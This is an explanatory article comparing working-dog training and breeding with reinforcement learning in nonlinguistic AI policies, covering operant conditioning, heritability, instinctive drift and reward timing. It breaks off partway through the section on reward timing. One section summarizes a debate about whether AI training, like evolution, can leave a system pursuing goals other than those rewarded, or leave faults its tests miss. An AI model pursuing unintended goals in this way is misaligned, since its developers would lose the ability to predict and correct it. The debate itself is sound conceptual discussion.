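# Working Animal Training and Reward-Based Training of AI: Shaping Behavior Without Shared Language

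## Working animals, reward training and learning machines

Working animals are animals trained and kept to do a job. Dogs have one of the longest records of such work. In *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, Hall, Johnston and colleagues (2021) date the earliest reports of dogs helping hunters to at least 9,000 years ago. Formal training is much more recent. Colonel Konrad Most published a manual in 1910 that still influences police and military trainers, the first official guide dog school opened in Germany in 1916, and wide use of detection dogs began during the Vietnam War. Over the same century, psychologists studied, mostly in rats and pigeons, how the consequences of an action change how likely an animal is to repeat it. Hall and colleagues find that this research has had little practical effect on working dog training, which trainers have largely passed down to one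 another.

Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), applies the same idea to computer programs. A program acts, receives a numerical score and changes its behavior to score higher. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began developing this into a general framework in the early 1980s, and in 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave them its Turing Award. ACM (2025) wrote in its announcement that learning from reward "has been familiar to animal trainers for thousands of years." Sutton had animals in mind from the start. He recalled in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work* that what he read about machine learning as a student dealt mostly with learning from examples, whereas animals "do things to get rewards." Despite their common origin, the two practices differ, because a trainer's rule of thumb may depend on something a machine lacks, such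 as hunger or a herding instinct.

### Three jobs

A guide dog leads a person who is blind or has low vision, and one of its basic tasks is handling curbs. Schools train the dog to stop at every curb and wait for the handler's command to go forward or turn, according to the Israel Guide Dog Center's *How does a person who is blind know* (2022). The handler knows from the stop that the sidewalk has ended, then listens to the traffic and decides whether to cross.

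A herding dog moves livestock, for example a flock of sheep from a yard into a pen. One dog can herd more than 80 sheep, according to *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments*, because sheep bunch together and flee as a group from a threat, in this case the dog. For *Sequential Analysis of Livestock Herding Dog and Sheep Interactions*, observers coded what dogs and sheep did in a yard and recorded a single sheep breaking away from the flock more than three times a minute on average. The dogs grouped and directed the sheep mostly by moving and stalking, and the observers recorded no bites.

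A detection animal searches for an odor and reports it with an alert, a trained response that the handler can see. The nonprofit APOPO trains rats to find landmines, and a rat alerts by scratching at the ground above the mine. APOPO (2025) announced that twenty of these rats passed external accreditation in December 2025 for work in Cambodia. Dogs more often sit or stare. *Dogs can discriminate between human baseline and psychological stress condition odours* describes two dogs that stood and stared at the sample they chose and two that sat with their noses on it. Either alert works as long as the people who read it know what it looks like.

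### Working without a shared language

A spoken command such as "sit" means nothing to a dog until training connects it to an action, and a trainer can turn almost any other signal into a command in the same way. In *Dogs' Body Language Relevant to Learning Achievement*, a handler held a piece of food between thumb and forefinger, let the dog sniff it, and moved the hand slowly up and over the dog's head. A dog that follows the hand tends to sit. The handler repeated the movement as often as possible in five-minute sessions, until the hand motion itself prompted the dog to sit. The handler started only if the dog was interested in the hand, to avoid linking an irrelevant movement to sitting.

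A more serious limit is that the trainer cannot state the purpose of the task. No one can tell a guide dog that its handler might fall into the road. The trainer can only reward the dog for stopping at curbs, and must separately train every distinction that would be obvious to a human guide who understood the purpose. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on guidework errors gives an example. If the dog lets its handler bump into an obstacle that the team should have walked around, the handler must not praise or feed the dog while touching the obstacle, because the dog would learn to treat it as a target. If the dog oversteps a curb, the handler should praise it quietly right there, because the curb *is* a target. Both mistakes begin with the same abrupt stop but call for opposite feedback a moment later.

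The trainer also cannot ask the animal what it has learned. A rat that scratches over every practice mine may be following the smell of the explosive, the plastic casing, or a blend of casing and local clay. All of these rules work perfectly on the practice field, and they produce different results only where the soil is different. Refusals are just as hard to interpret. When a dog will not go forward and seems afraid, Pilot Dogs' *Dog Behavior* (2023), a lecture for guide dog handlers, advises a gentle tug on the leash and then no more force, since the dog may have a legitimate reason to stay put. Because the dog cannot explain, the handler can ask a passer-by what it is looking at.

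### Operant conditioning, with one dog and one odor

Suppose a trainer wants a dog to sit whenever it smells TNT, the main explosive in most landmines. The dog sniffs along a row of tins, and when it sits at the tin with TNT it gets a piece of chicken. Psychologists call this operant conditioning: the dog's own action brings a consequence, and the consequence changes how often the dog repeats the action. (Getting a first sit to reward, and telling the dog exactly which moment earned the chicken, are skills of their own.)

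Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more likely, and punishment is one that makes it less likely. Both are defined by their effect, whatever the trainer intended. If the dog sits at TNT more often after getting chicken, the chicken was reinforcement. A leash jerk after a sit at an empty tin is punishment only if the dog then sits at empty tins less often. For this reason, *Does training method matter?*, a study of dog training schools that counted jerks and treats on video, refers to "intended" punishment throughout. Psychologists also call a consequence positive when it adds something and negative when it takes something away. Releasing the pressure on a leash once the dog does what the trainer wants, an example from *Improving dog training methods*, is therefore negative reinforcement. People often misuse that term to mean punishment.

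A cue is any signal that sets off a learned behavior. Here the smell of TNT becomes a cue for sitting. The trainer's habit of slowing down near the right tin may also become a cue, although nobody meant it as one. The trainer wants discrimination, meaning that the dog sits in response to TNT but not to coffee, an empty tin or the trainer slowing down.

If a trainer stops rewarding a dog with food for sitting, the dog sits less and less. This decline is called extinction, and it does not erase the learning. When the trainer brings back the food, the dog usually starts sitting again much faster than it first learned to. Researchers call this fast reacquisition, and its biology remains poorly understood, according to *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia*, a review of models of the brain.

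Generalization means performing a trained behavior in conditions different from those in training. A dog that learned to sit when it found a scent in tins in a quiet room may not sit when the scent is in a suitcase at a railway station. Hall and colleagues describe dogs that had learned to find pure potassium chlorate, a chemical that bomb makers use, but struggled to find it in mixtures unless they had also trained on the mixtures.

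### How a program learns from reward

A simulated robot with a chemical sensor can stand in for the dog. At each time step the robot receives an observation (the sensor's reading), takes an action (stop or walk on) and gets a reward, which is a number produced by a reward function that the designer wrote. The robot's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) define it as the probability of each action in each state, where a state is the situation the robot is in. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, but two numbers are enough to show how it learns.

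An action's score has to include what comes later, as a good move in chess may pay off only at the end of the game. The usual measure is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward that arrives one step after the action, r₂ is the reward a step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The return does not show which of several earlier actions deserves the credit, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

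Let the sensor register TNT. The policy holds one number for each action, a preference w, and converts the two preferences into a probability:

P(stop) = e^w(stop) / (e^w(stop) + e^w(walk on))

Both preferences start at 0, so the robot stops half the time. Say that it stops, has no further choice to make, and receives a reward of 1 at the third step, which gives a return of 0.81. A standard update rule called REINFORCE raises the preference for the action taken by the return times one minus that action's probability, and lowers the preference for the other action by the return times the other action's probability. With a step size of 1:

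w(stop) = 0 + 0.81 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.405

w(walk on) = 0 − 0.81 × 0.5 = −0.405

The probability of stopping rises from 50% to 69%. A second stop with the same reward takes it to 79%, a smaller gain because stopping was already the likelier action. Other consequences of the first stop would have led elsewhere:

| What follows the first stop | Return | Chance of stopping next time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 at the first step | 1 | 73% |
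| Reward of 1 at the third step | 0.81 | 69% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |
| Penalty of 1 at the first step | −1 | 27% |

As the "nothing" row shows, an unrewarded stop changes nothing under this simple rule, while a dog that is no longer rewarded for sitting will gradually quit. Whether a machine shows this kind of extinction depends on the algorithm. Najar and Chetouani also describe actor-critic methods, in which the program keeps a running prediction of future reward and adjusts its policy by the gap between prediction and outcome. If the program predicts 0.8 and the episode ends with nothing, the error is −0.8 and stopping becomes less likely. This version is closer to the animal, and neuroscientists have had a candidate for such an error signal in the brain since the 1990s, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023).

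### Which machines the comparison concerns

A dog or a rat is fairly compared with a nonlinguistic policy, one that neither reads nor produces language. Some of these policies play games. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, took in a board position and put out a move. Others control robots, and ACM gives the example of a robot hand that learned in simulation to handle a Rubik's Cube and then handled a physical one. No one could have explained the job to either system. *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the feedback in reinforcement learning as a reward or a penalty rather than an instruction about what the learner should have done.

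Chatbots such as ChatGPT also undergo reward training, but only after learning from an enormous amount of text, so they can already process sentences when the rewards begin. A user can type an instruction that nobody has typed before and get new behavior without giving a reward. Unlike a dog trainer, the user can also ask the system what it is doing and get an answer, though the answer may be wrong. For these reasons, evidence from working animals applies much less directly to systems that follow written instructions.

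Sound does not determine whether a learning system is linguistic. A robot that learns by reward to turn left at a beep is nonlinguistic, because the beep works as a cue, much like a shepherd's whistle.

### What the two learners share, and where they differ

Working animals and AI programs that don't use language both learn from the consequences of their actions, and neither can be told what the work is for. Researchers can also give them similar tasks. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a simulated arena where a program must press a button and then go and collect its reward. The task is modelled on the chambers in which laboratory animals press a lever for food. The environment comes with 900 test set-ups drawn from research on animal cognition. Even if a program and a rat scored equally well, they might not have learned in the same way, and there are at least four reasons to doubt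 that they did.

Inherited behavior is probably the largest difference between working animals and learning machines. A policy network typically starts from random numbers, whereas a sheepdog starts with a predatory instinct that breeders have modified over generations. Among sheepdogs that owners removed as unsuitable, 54.3% lacked natural herding ability and only 9.1% had training difficulties (Pilarczyk, Pilarczyk and colleagues, 2026, *The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background*). Instinct can also interfere with a dog's work. Pilot Dogs warns that training never eliminates it entirely, and that most handlers will have to manage some of it throughout the dog's working life.

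Food works as a reward for animals without any teaching because it meets a biological need, while praise and clicks gain their value by association with something like food, as Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on motivation explains. The most effective reward can vary with the job. Pilarczyk and colleagues report that access to the sheep was the most effective reward for herding dogs and that verbal praise had limited effect. A machine's reward is whatever number the designer chose, and it does not become less effective through satiation. Consequences can also affect an animal's emotions as well as how often it repeats an act, and the update rule above has no equivalent of this emotional effect. Pilot Dogs, for example, tells handlers not to correct a frightened dog because the correction is likely to make it more afraid.

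The number of trials differs because training an animal is slow and every trial takes up a person's time. APOPO needs about a year to train a rat. The robot hand did all its reinforcement learning in simulation, where dropping the cube does no harm and many copies of the program can practice at once. An engineer can therefore use a method that wastes most of its attempts, which would be impractical for a trainer with limited time and an animal that gets tired.

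Finally, the animal keeps learning after it starts work. Guide Dogs for the Blind warns that if a handler lets an error pass, the dog may take it as acceptable and is likely to repeat it. So the handler goes on teaching for years, even without meaning to. AI researchers have mostly treated learning as something that ends. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize their field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as continual adaptation. Engineers usually train a policy until it is good enough, then fix its parameters and put it to work. A policy fixed in this way cannot pick up bad habits from a careless user, but it also cannot learn from its mistakes until someone trains it again.

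## Breeding and selecting animals for the work

A guide dog school chooses a dog's parents and decides whether the dog is worth training before its training begins. The British charity Guide Dogs breeds around 1,300 puppies a year, according to *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors*, and volunteers raise them until they are old enough to train. *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* followed 1,401 of the charity's dogs. They entered training at an average age of 14 months, and those that qualified did so at 22 months. The dogs that the charity withdrew for their behavior left at 17 months on average, after well over a year of care. Better prediction would save much of the money spent on their care and spare unsuitable dogs the stress of starting training.

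### Who passes and who fails

Recent pass rates run from about 30% to just over 60%. At the Israel Guide Dog Center, 314 of 990 dogs (32%) became guide dogs or breeding dogs (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models*). That count treats dogs that went on to other assistance work as failures. The rate was higher at Auburn University in Alabama, which breeds detection dogs. There, 190 of 304 dogs (62.5%) went into service or were good enough to breed from (Zheng, Lazarowski and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral components define operational suitability metric for detection dog success*). *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* estimates that assistance dog programs generally drop 50–70% of the dogs they train, and up to 80% of those that come from shelters.

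Pass rates are a poor guide to whether breeding works. *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population* reports a 60% pass rate among dogs from the general population and cites a rate of 43% at an American organization with its own breeding program. But the American figure leaves out the dogs that the organization kept for breeding. An organization with plenty of puppies can also be stricter than a small one that struggles to find them.

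A fairer test compares bred and donated dogs within one school. Goddard and Beilharz (1982) made this comparison in *Genetic and Environmental Factors Affecting the Suitability of Dogs as Guide Dogs*, using the records of 1,031 dogs born between 1963 and 1975. The Australian guide dog association placed both groups with volunteers when the dogs were 6 to 12 weeks old. 38% of the dogs it had bred succeeded, compared with 19% of the donated dogs.

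Between 65% and 77% of dogs that fail do so because of their behavior, and each dismissed dog is a loss of more than $12,000, according to *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* (Riser, Russenberger and colleagues, 2026). In the Australian records the main problem was fear, which ruled out 27% of the bred dogs and 44% of the donated ones. Among dogs that were not too fearful, the donated ones were also worse on distraction by other dogs. Distraction seemed slightly less common among donated dogs overall because trainers tended to reject fearful dogs early, so many donated dogs left before anyone could see how they behaved around other dogs.

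About 70% of qualified British guide dogs work until a normal retirement. The charity withdraws the rest early, 14% for health reasons and 16% for their behavior.

### Testing puppies and young adults

Testing puppies at eight weeks would save the most money, but puppy tests have been inconsistent at predicting later success. Troisi, Mills and colleagues (2019) review several studies in *Behavioral and Cognitive Factors That Affect the Success of Scent Detection Dogs*. In one, puppies under seven weeks old that chased and fetched a ball, and followed a rag dragged away from them, were more likely to pass certification later. In another, fetching at eight weeks correlated with success in police dog training. A third found only weak correlations with success in military and guide dog training. Troisi and colleagues also note a growing concern that a puppy may score differently when retested.

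*Spotlight on Assistance Dogs* summarizes a more encouraging comparison of guide dog schools in several countries. Schools that tested puppies, and schools that tried dogs out in the field, had more dogs still working a year after training. Structured temperament tests for adult dogs were not associated with this outcome. But schools differ in many other ways, so the tests may not be the cause.

Auburn has one of the most detailed records. Its trainers score each dog at 3, 6, 10 and 12 months of age, on scales from 1 to 5. Some scores concern the search, such as how hard the dog works and how firmly it holds on to a toy, and others concern composure on odd surfaces, around people and near traffic. The trainer also gives one overall score for suitability for detection work. Zheng and colleagues used the 180 dogs with complete records to test how well these scores predicted the outcome.

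At 12 months, the trainer's overall score alone correctly classified 74.3% of the dogs as successes or failures, compared with 74.7% for a model that used all the available information. At three months, the overall score was right 63.2% of the time, barely better than predicting success for every puppy, which would be right 62.5% of the time. Dogs that would later succeed and those that would later fail had similar scores at three months. By 12 months, the successful dogs' scores had risen by 30% on average, while the others' had stayed flat.

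Zheng and colleagues then tried to replace the trainer's judgment with a weighted sum of five of the individual scores. At three months, these were effort, hunting, possessiveness of the toy, independence and excitability, with 82% of the weight given to search. By 12 months, the weight was split almost evenly between search and composure. The formula agreed closely with the trainers' overall scores (the rank correlation was at least 0.84 at every age), but it was much worse at predicting whether the dogs would succeed. At 12 months it was right only 61.7% of the time, about as good as predicting that every dog will pass. However, 76.7% of the dogs it picked did succeed. It would therefore suit a buyer who wants a few safe choices, but a program that relied on it would reject many good dogs.

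The trainers evidently notice things that the five scores leave out, and the Israeli data support this. Solomon and colleagues built a model on a standard behavior checklist, then added the trainers' written comments, which a language model had converted into numbers. The comments raised the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful dog above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, from 0.73 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance). But trainers' opinions may also influence which dogs a center keeps, in which case the comments would partly predict the center's own decisions.

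Even with the comments, a school has to balance the risk of rejecting dogs that would succeed against the risk of training dogs that would fail. If the Israeli center set the model's cutoff to keep 90% of the dogs that would succeed, it could turn away 61% of the unsuitable dogs before training. If it set the cutoff to keep 99%, it could turn away only 9% of the unsuitable dogs.

### Heritability and the breeder's equation

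At three and six months, the best predictor of an Auburn dog's success was the litter it came from. Littermates share their mother's care and their first weeks of life as well as their parents, so a litter's success does not prove that it has good genes. Geneticists try to separate the effects of genes from those of early environment by comparing different kinds of relatives, such as puppies with the same father but different mothers.

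The result is an estimate of heritability, written h², the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to inherited differences. If fear of strangers has a heritability of 0.2 in a group of dogs, inherited differences account for a fifth of the variation in that fear among them. This does not mean that a fifth of any one dog's fear comes from its genes. The estimate also applies only to one population at one time. If every puppy had the same upbringing, heritability would rise, because differences in upbringing would no longer add to the variation.

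Breeders want to know heritability because it tells them how fast selection can work. The breeder's equation is:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average score of the dogs chosen as parents minus the average of the whole population. R, the response, is the expected improvement in the next generation. Suppose a school scores its dogs for calmness from 0 to 100 and the average is 50. It breeds only from dogs that average 60, so S is 10. With a heritability of 0.2, R is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the puppies should average 52. The puppies do not inherit the other 8 points of their parents' advantage, which came from upbringing, luck and errors in scoring.

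Measured heritabilities for guide dog traits vary widely. Goddard and Beilharz estimated theirs from 394 dogs. Riser and colleagues used checklist scores for thousands of Labradors from two schools, in New York and Australia. *Breeding values and index creation for health and behavior traits* (Thorsrud, Evans and colleagues, 2025) covers 844 Labradors from The Seeing Eye, a guide dog school in New Jersey. The last column shows what each figure would mean for the imaginary school above.

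| Trait | Source | h² | Gain if S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection for fearfulness | Goddard and Beilharz | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| Overall success | Goddard and Beilharz | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| Poor manners with people | Riser and colleagues | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| Distraction | Thorsrud and colleagues | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Distraction by other dogs | Goddard and Beilharz | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Retreating from a known person | Riser and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.8 |
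| Overall success | Thorsrud and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The two figures for overall success differ by a factor of ten, partly because the samples differed. The Australian records covered every puppy the association had placed with a volunteer, including the very fearful ones. The Seeing Eye's dogs had already passed early health and temperament screening and completed six to eight weeks of training, so the dogs whose failures were easiest to trace to inheritance may already have been excluded. The Seeing Eye had also been selecting its breeding dogs for decades, which tends to reduce inherited variation. The Australian estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.13.

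For dogs in other kinds of service work, Riser and colleagues cite an older study whose heritability estimates ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 for German shepherds and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Labradors. Herding also has a clearly inherited basis, but the best evidence for it is the behavior itself, described below.

The equation also explains a disappointing result in the Australian program. The school-bred dogs were better than the donated ones from early on, but their lead did not grow. Goddard and Beilharz blame bringing in breeding dogs from outside. In the imaginary school, puppies that average 52 could become the parents of a still better generation. If the school instead keeps buying parents from the outside population, whose average is 50, its puppies will continue to average 52.

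### Estimated breeding values

A breeder who picks parents by their own scores alone will often pick dogs that were just lucky. An estimated breeding value corrects for this by predicting how much of a dog's advantage it will pass on. *A Solution for the Shortage of Detection Dogs* explains that the estimate combines the dog's record with those of its relatives, giving more weight to close relatives.

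If a trait has a heritability (h²) of 0.2 and a male scores 10 points above average, his estimated breeding value from that score alone is 0.2 × 10 = +2. The accuracy of this estimate, meaning its correlation with the true value, is √0.2, or about 0.45. Suppose he then has 20 puppies, each with a different, average mother, and their mean score is 3 points above average. Each puppy gets half its genes from him, so his breeding value should be about twice their advantage. To correct for the small sample, the standard formula multiplies that advantage by 2n/(n + k), where n is the number of puppies and k = (4 − h²)/h², here 19. This gives 3 × 40/39, or about +3.1, with an accuracy of about 0.72, but the estimate is available only after he has had the 20 puppies.

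Genetic testing can help predict young dogs' breeding values. A pedigree shows only that littermates share half their genes on average, while DNA shows how much two particular littermates share. Riser and colleagues hid the records of 100 dogs and their offspring, then predicted the 100 dogs' breeding values from the remaining data. Pedigrees alone gave an average accuracy of 0.46 across 17 behavior traits. Adding DNA from about 1,000 dogs raised the average to 0.50, though the gain was not statistically significant for seven of the traits. The researchers expect larger gains as schools test more dogs, as happened with dairy cattle.

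Breeding values have worked best on physical traits. Thorsrud and colleagues credit them with a substantial reduction in hip dysplasia, a malformation of the joint, in guide dogs since the 1980s. Behavior is harder to select for, partly because breeders need reliable scores and behavior is hard to score consistently. Goddard and Beilharz found in *Genetics of traits which determine the suitability of dogs as guide-dogs* (1983) that agreement between trainers who scored the same traits ranged from zero to 0.7.

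### What a herding dog inherits

A hunting wolf stares at its prey, stalks it, chases it, seizes it with a bite and kills it. The biologist Raymond Coppinger argued that breeders had made different working dogs by strengthening some steps in this sequence and weakening others. Border collies have an exaggerated stare, stalk and chase, but the bites that seize and kill are weak or absent. Heelers, which drive cattle, keep the seizing bite and use it on the animals' heels. Dogs that guard flocks show little of the sequence, so a shepherd can leave them alone with lambs.

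*Population Structure Analysis of the Border Collie Dog Breed in Hungary* reports that breeders of Border collies selected first for herding instinct, then for willingness to accept human guidance, then for speed. Old Hemp, one of the breed's founding dogs, worked without barking. He approached sheep carefully and controlled them with an intense stare, which shepherds call "eye". The dogs in the sheepyard study described earlier worked in much the same way, moving and stalking without a recorded bite.

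Because collies are bred to stalk, a trainer doesn't have to reward a young dog for each small step toward stalking. The trainer does have to bring the stalk under control, so that the dog starts, stops and changes direction on command. Breeding has not fully suppressed the final steps of the hunt, though. A collie under pressure may still bite a sheep, and a judge at a herding trial can disqualify it for doing so.

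### When inherited behavior displaces rewarded behavior

Inherited behavior helps a collie because it fits the job. When it does not fit, training can fail, as Keller and Marian Breland found. They had studied with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who led research on operant conditioning, and had started an Arkansas business that trained animals for shows and advertisements. In their first report, in 1951, they were optimistic that laboratory methods would work almost anywhere. Ten years and more than 6,000 animals later, they described a series of failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961).

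In one of them, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for a food reward. It easily learned to pick up a coin but was reluctant to let go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and held on to it for several seconds before dropping it in. When the task changed to two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This behavior only delayed the food, so by the ordinary rules of conditioning it should have faded. Instead it got worse, and the Brelands gave up on the act.

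Pigs' trained behavior deteriorated more slowly. A pig learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" and at first did so eagerly. Over the following weeks it began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with its snout, toss them in the air and push them again. The Brelands thought the pig might not be hungry enough, so they fed it less, but it kept pushing the coins with its snout. Eventually it needed about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet.

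Raccoons rub and dip their food, and pigs root for theirs. Once a coin reliably led to food, the animals began to treat the coin like food. The Brelands named this *instinctive drift*, in which a learned behavior gradually shifts toward an inherited one that resembles it, even when the animal loses its reward as a result. These reports come from a business, not controlled experiments, and they do not show how common the problem is. But even one case of a raccoon getting worse with practice refutes the claim that reward can train any animal to perform any action.

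In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Bailey recalls that biologists and anthropologists welcomed the paper, while many behavior analysts thought she and her husband had abandoned the field. Skinner at first thought so too, but he and the couple later reconciled.

### Side effects of selection

Selecting for one trait can change others. A single gene may affect several parts of the body, and genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. If a breeder uses only a few parents, the next generation also gets whatever else those parents carry.

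The most famous evidence comes from silver foxes in Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding animals from a fur farm in 1959, choosing only those least fearful and aggressive toward people. Within a few decades, he and his successor, Lyudmila Trut, had foxes that wagged their tails and licked their keepers. Some also had patches of white fur, floppy ears or curled tails, although nobody had selected for these traits. Many biologists took this as proof that tameness brings other changes with it.

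In 2020 Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues challenged that conclusion. They traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century, and found that some foxes were tame or had spotted coats before Belyaev began. With a small founding group, a rare coat pattern can become common by chance or inbreeding. Their criticism doesn't affect the main result, that the foxes became much tamer under selection, but it casts doubt on the supposed package of physical changes.

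In working dogs, the side effects are less dramatic. Goddard and Beilharz found no negative correlations among the traits that guide dog trainers want, so a school should be able to improve several at once. Health involves more trade-offs. *Genetic evaluation of guide dogs in the UK* found that dogs with more Labrador ancestry were more prone to elbow dysplasia but less prone to Horner's syndrome, a nerve disorder. Border collies and related breeds suffer from a form of collapse after hard exercise. *Heritability and Genomic Architecture of Episodic Exercise-Induced Collapse in Border Collies* (Norton, Minor and colleagues, 2021) estimates its heritability at 49–61%, which makes it strongly inherited but does not show that selection for herding caused it.

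Traits selected for work can become a problem when a dog's circumstances change. Breeders want protection dogs to be energetic, reactive and highly motivated, but these qualities make them difficult pets if they fail their training.

### Does AI training resemble breeding?

Breeding has become part of an argument about AI safety. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI training to natural selection. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans invented contraception. Similarly, an AI system may end up pursuing something quite different from what its training rewarded.

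Critics of this comparison argue that selective breeding is the closer match. Nobody designed the environment humans evolved in, but a developer chooses both the training environment and what counts as success in it, as a dog breeder does. Breeders selected dogs for behaving well around people, and most dogs do. The critics add that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network, is much more precise than breeding. It calculates a correction for every adjustable number in the network, while a breeder has to wait for a puppy with better traits to be born.

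A dog breeder starts with an animal whose nature was mostly fixed over thousands of generations, and its offspring vary within familiar limits. A neural network has no such history, so two networks that pass the same tests may differ greatly in ways that nobody tested. Selection controls only the traits that affect which candidates are selected. Tigers, for example, are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so no selection pressure favored a color that would also hide them from humans. Training may likewise leave a system with conspicuous faults that its tests do not detect.

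This reply is right that untested behavior is a risk, but it may overstate how arbitrary that behavior is. There is considerable evidence that training favors simple solutions among the many that fit the data. If so, the practical danger is that the simplest rule that fits the training is not the one the designer meant. The designer can investigate this by changing the training conditions.

A more basic objection is that analogies are the wrong tool. People who expect AI to be dangerous compare it to a young chimpanzee that may one day attack its owner. They could as easily compare it to a golden retriever, and neither comparison is evidence about how an AI system works. Defenders of analogies respond that no one has a complete theory of future systems, and that extrapolating from current trends also assumes that different things are alike. Both points are true, but they only justify using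 an analogy to suggest what to look for. What we can learn from breeding about a game-playing AI or a walking robot depends on which parts of breeding and AI training match.

### What corresponds to breeding in a nonlinguistic policy

Breeding corresponds more closely to the choices a designer makes before reward training begins, and to selecting among finished policies, than to reward training itself. The update rule in the previous section changes a policy in response to the consequences of its own actions, much as rewarding a dog with chicken changes its behavior within its lifetime.

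One such decision is the network's architecture. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter to every part of an image, so it does not have to learn separately to recognize an object on the left and on the right. This built-in advantage is much more general than a collie's instinct to stalk.

Pretraining can supply more specific behavior. AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play in 2017 and, after about five million games against itself, beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero also had a better architecture, so the match does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, it shows that a policy can succeed without any "instinct" when practice is very easy to generate.

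Instinctive drift is also an unreliable prediction for pretrained policies, and an engineer who relied on it could guard against the wrong failure. In 2024, Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues reported on policies that had learned from earlier play of the computer game NetHack before training for reward. Early in reward training, the policies mostly played the opening levels, and they lost skills they had already learned for later ones. Methods that preserved those skills raised the best score from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points. In the Brelands' pigs, by contrast, inherited behavior displaced what reward had taught.

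The closest match to breeding in AI is choosing among training runs. For a 2018 paper, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings, changing only the random numbers. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average results differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms. A developer who keeps the best of several runs is selecting much as a kennel does. DeepMind went further when it trained 30 agents at once to play a capture-the-flag video game. From time to time, it replaced a weak agent's network with a copy of a stronger one's and slightly altered its settings.

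The breeder's equation works out differently for copied policies because a copy inherits everything from the original, while a puppy gets half its genes from each parent. Only the part of the winning policy's advantage that came from luck in the test disappears. Suppose ten policies average 50 points, the best scores 60, and half of the variation in scores is luck. On a second test, the winner and all its copies should score about 55. The copies also keep every trait that the test did not measure. If a developer picks a walking robot's policy for its speed on dry ground, every copy will share whatever habits that policy has on ice, whereas puppies in a litter would differ.

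## Choosing the reward and marking the right moment

A dog that passes selection has a suitable temperament but does not yet know the job. Its trainer has to decide which reward to use, how soon and how often to give it, and whether to punish mistakes as well.

### Food, toys and the work itself

Food is the simplest reward, but the dog's appetite limits the number of repetitions, even though trainers often work before meals and use its daily ration as the reward. Toys avoid this problem if the dog is keen enough on them. According to *Selecting Dogs for Explosives Detection*, such a dog can repeat a task hundreds of times for a toy, probably because chasing and holding it draws on the inherited hunting sequence. The American military prefers toys, while the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives prefers food. Japan Customs trainers rewarded the 624 dogs in *Genetic dissection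 of behavioral traits related to successful training* with tug-of-war and never with food. Most of the handlers surveyed for *Cadaver Dogs and the Deathly Hallows* combined several rewards.

Dogs in general seem to prefer food. In *Efficacy of Edible and Leisure Reinforcers with Domestic Dogs*, dogs completed more trials for food than for a favorite leisure item, and worked harder for food when each reward required more effort. Toys therefore probably succeed in detection work in large part because the dogs are selected for loving them.

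For some dogs, the strongest reward is the work itself. *Identifying and Resolving End of Session Cues in Substance Detection Canine Training* notes that no toy or treat may match the hunt for a dog with a strong urge to chase. A dog that drops its ball after a find may look unmotivated to an assessor when it is actually giving up the ball to search again. Trainers of herding dogs can also take the work away as a penalty. Johnson and Wynne (2024), in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, cite an experiment in which blocking a dog's access to a sheep was enough to reduce its attempts to approach.

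A more exciting reward is not always better for learning. *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* (Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues, Auburn University, 2025) found that the dogs keenest on a ball needed more trials to learn to sit for it, perhaps because they were too excited. Keenness made no difference once the dogs moved on to odors.

### How soon and how often

The sooner a reward follows an act, the faster the dog connects the two. Detection trainers have traditionally tried to shorten the delay by throwing the ball so that it lands where the odor is. But the ball may leave its own smell on the target, and a strong rubber smell can mask a faint explosive one. If the explosive is sensitive, a ball or an excited dog could set off the training sample. The trainer also has to stand close by, so the dog may learn to watch the trainer's body instead of using its nose. Standing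 farther back prevents this but delays the reward.

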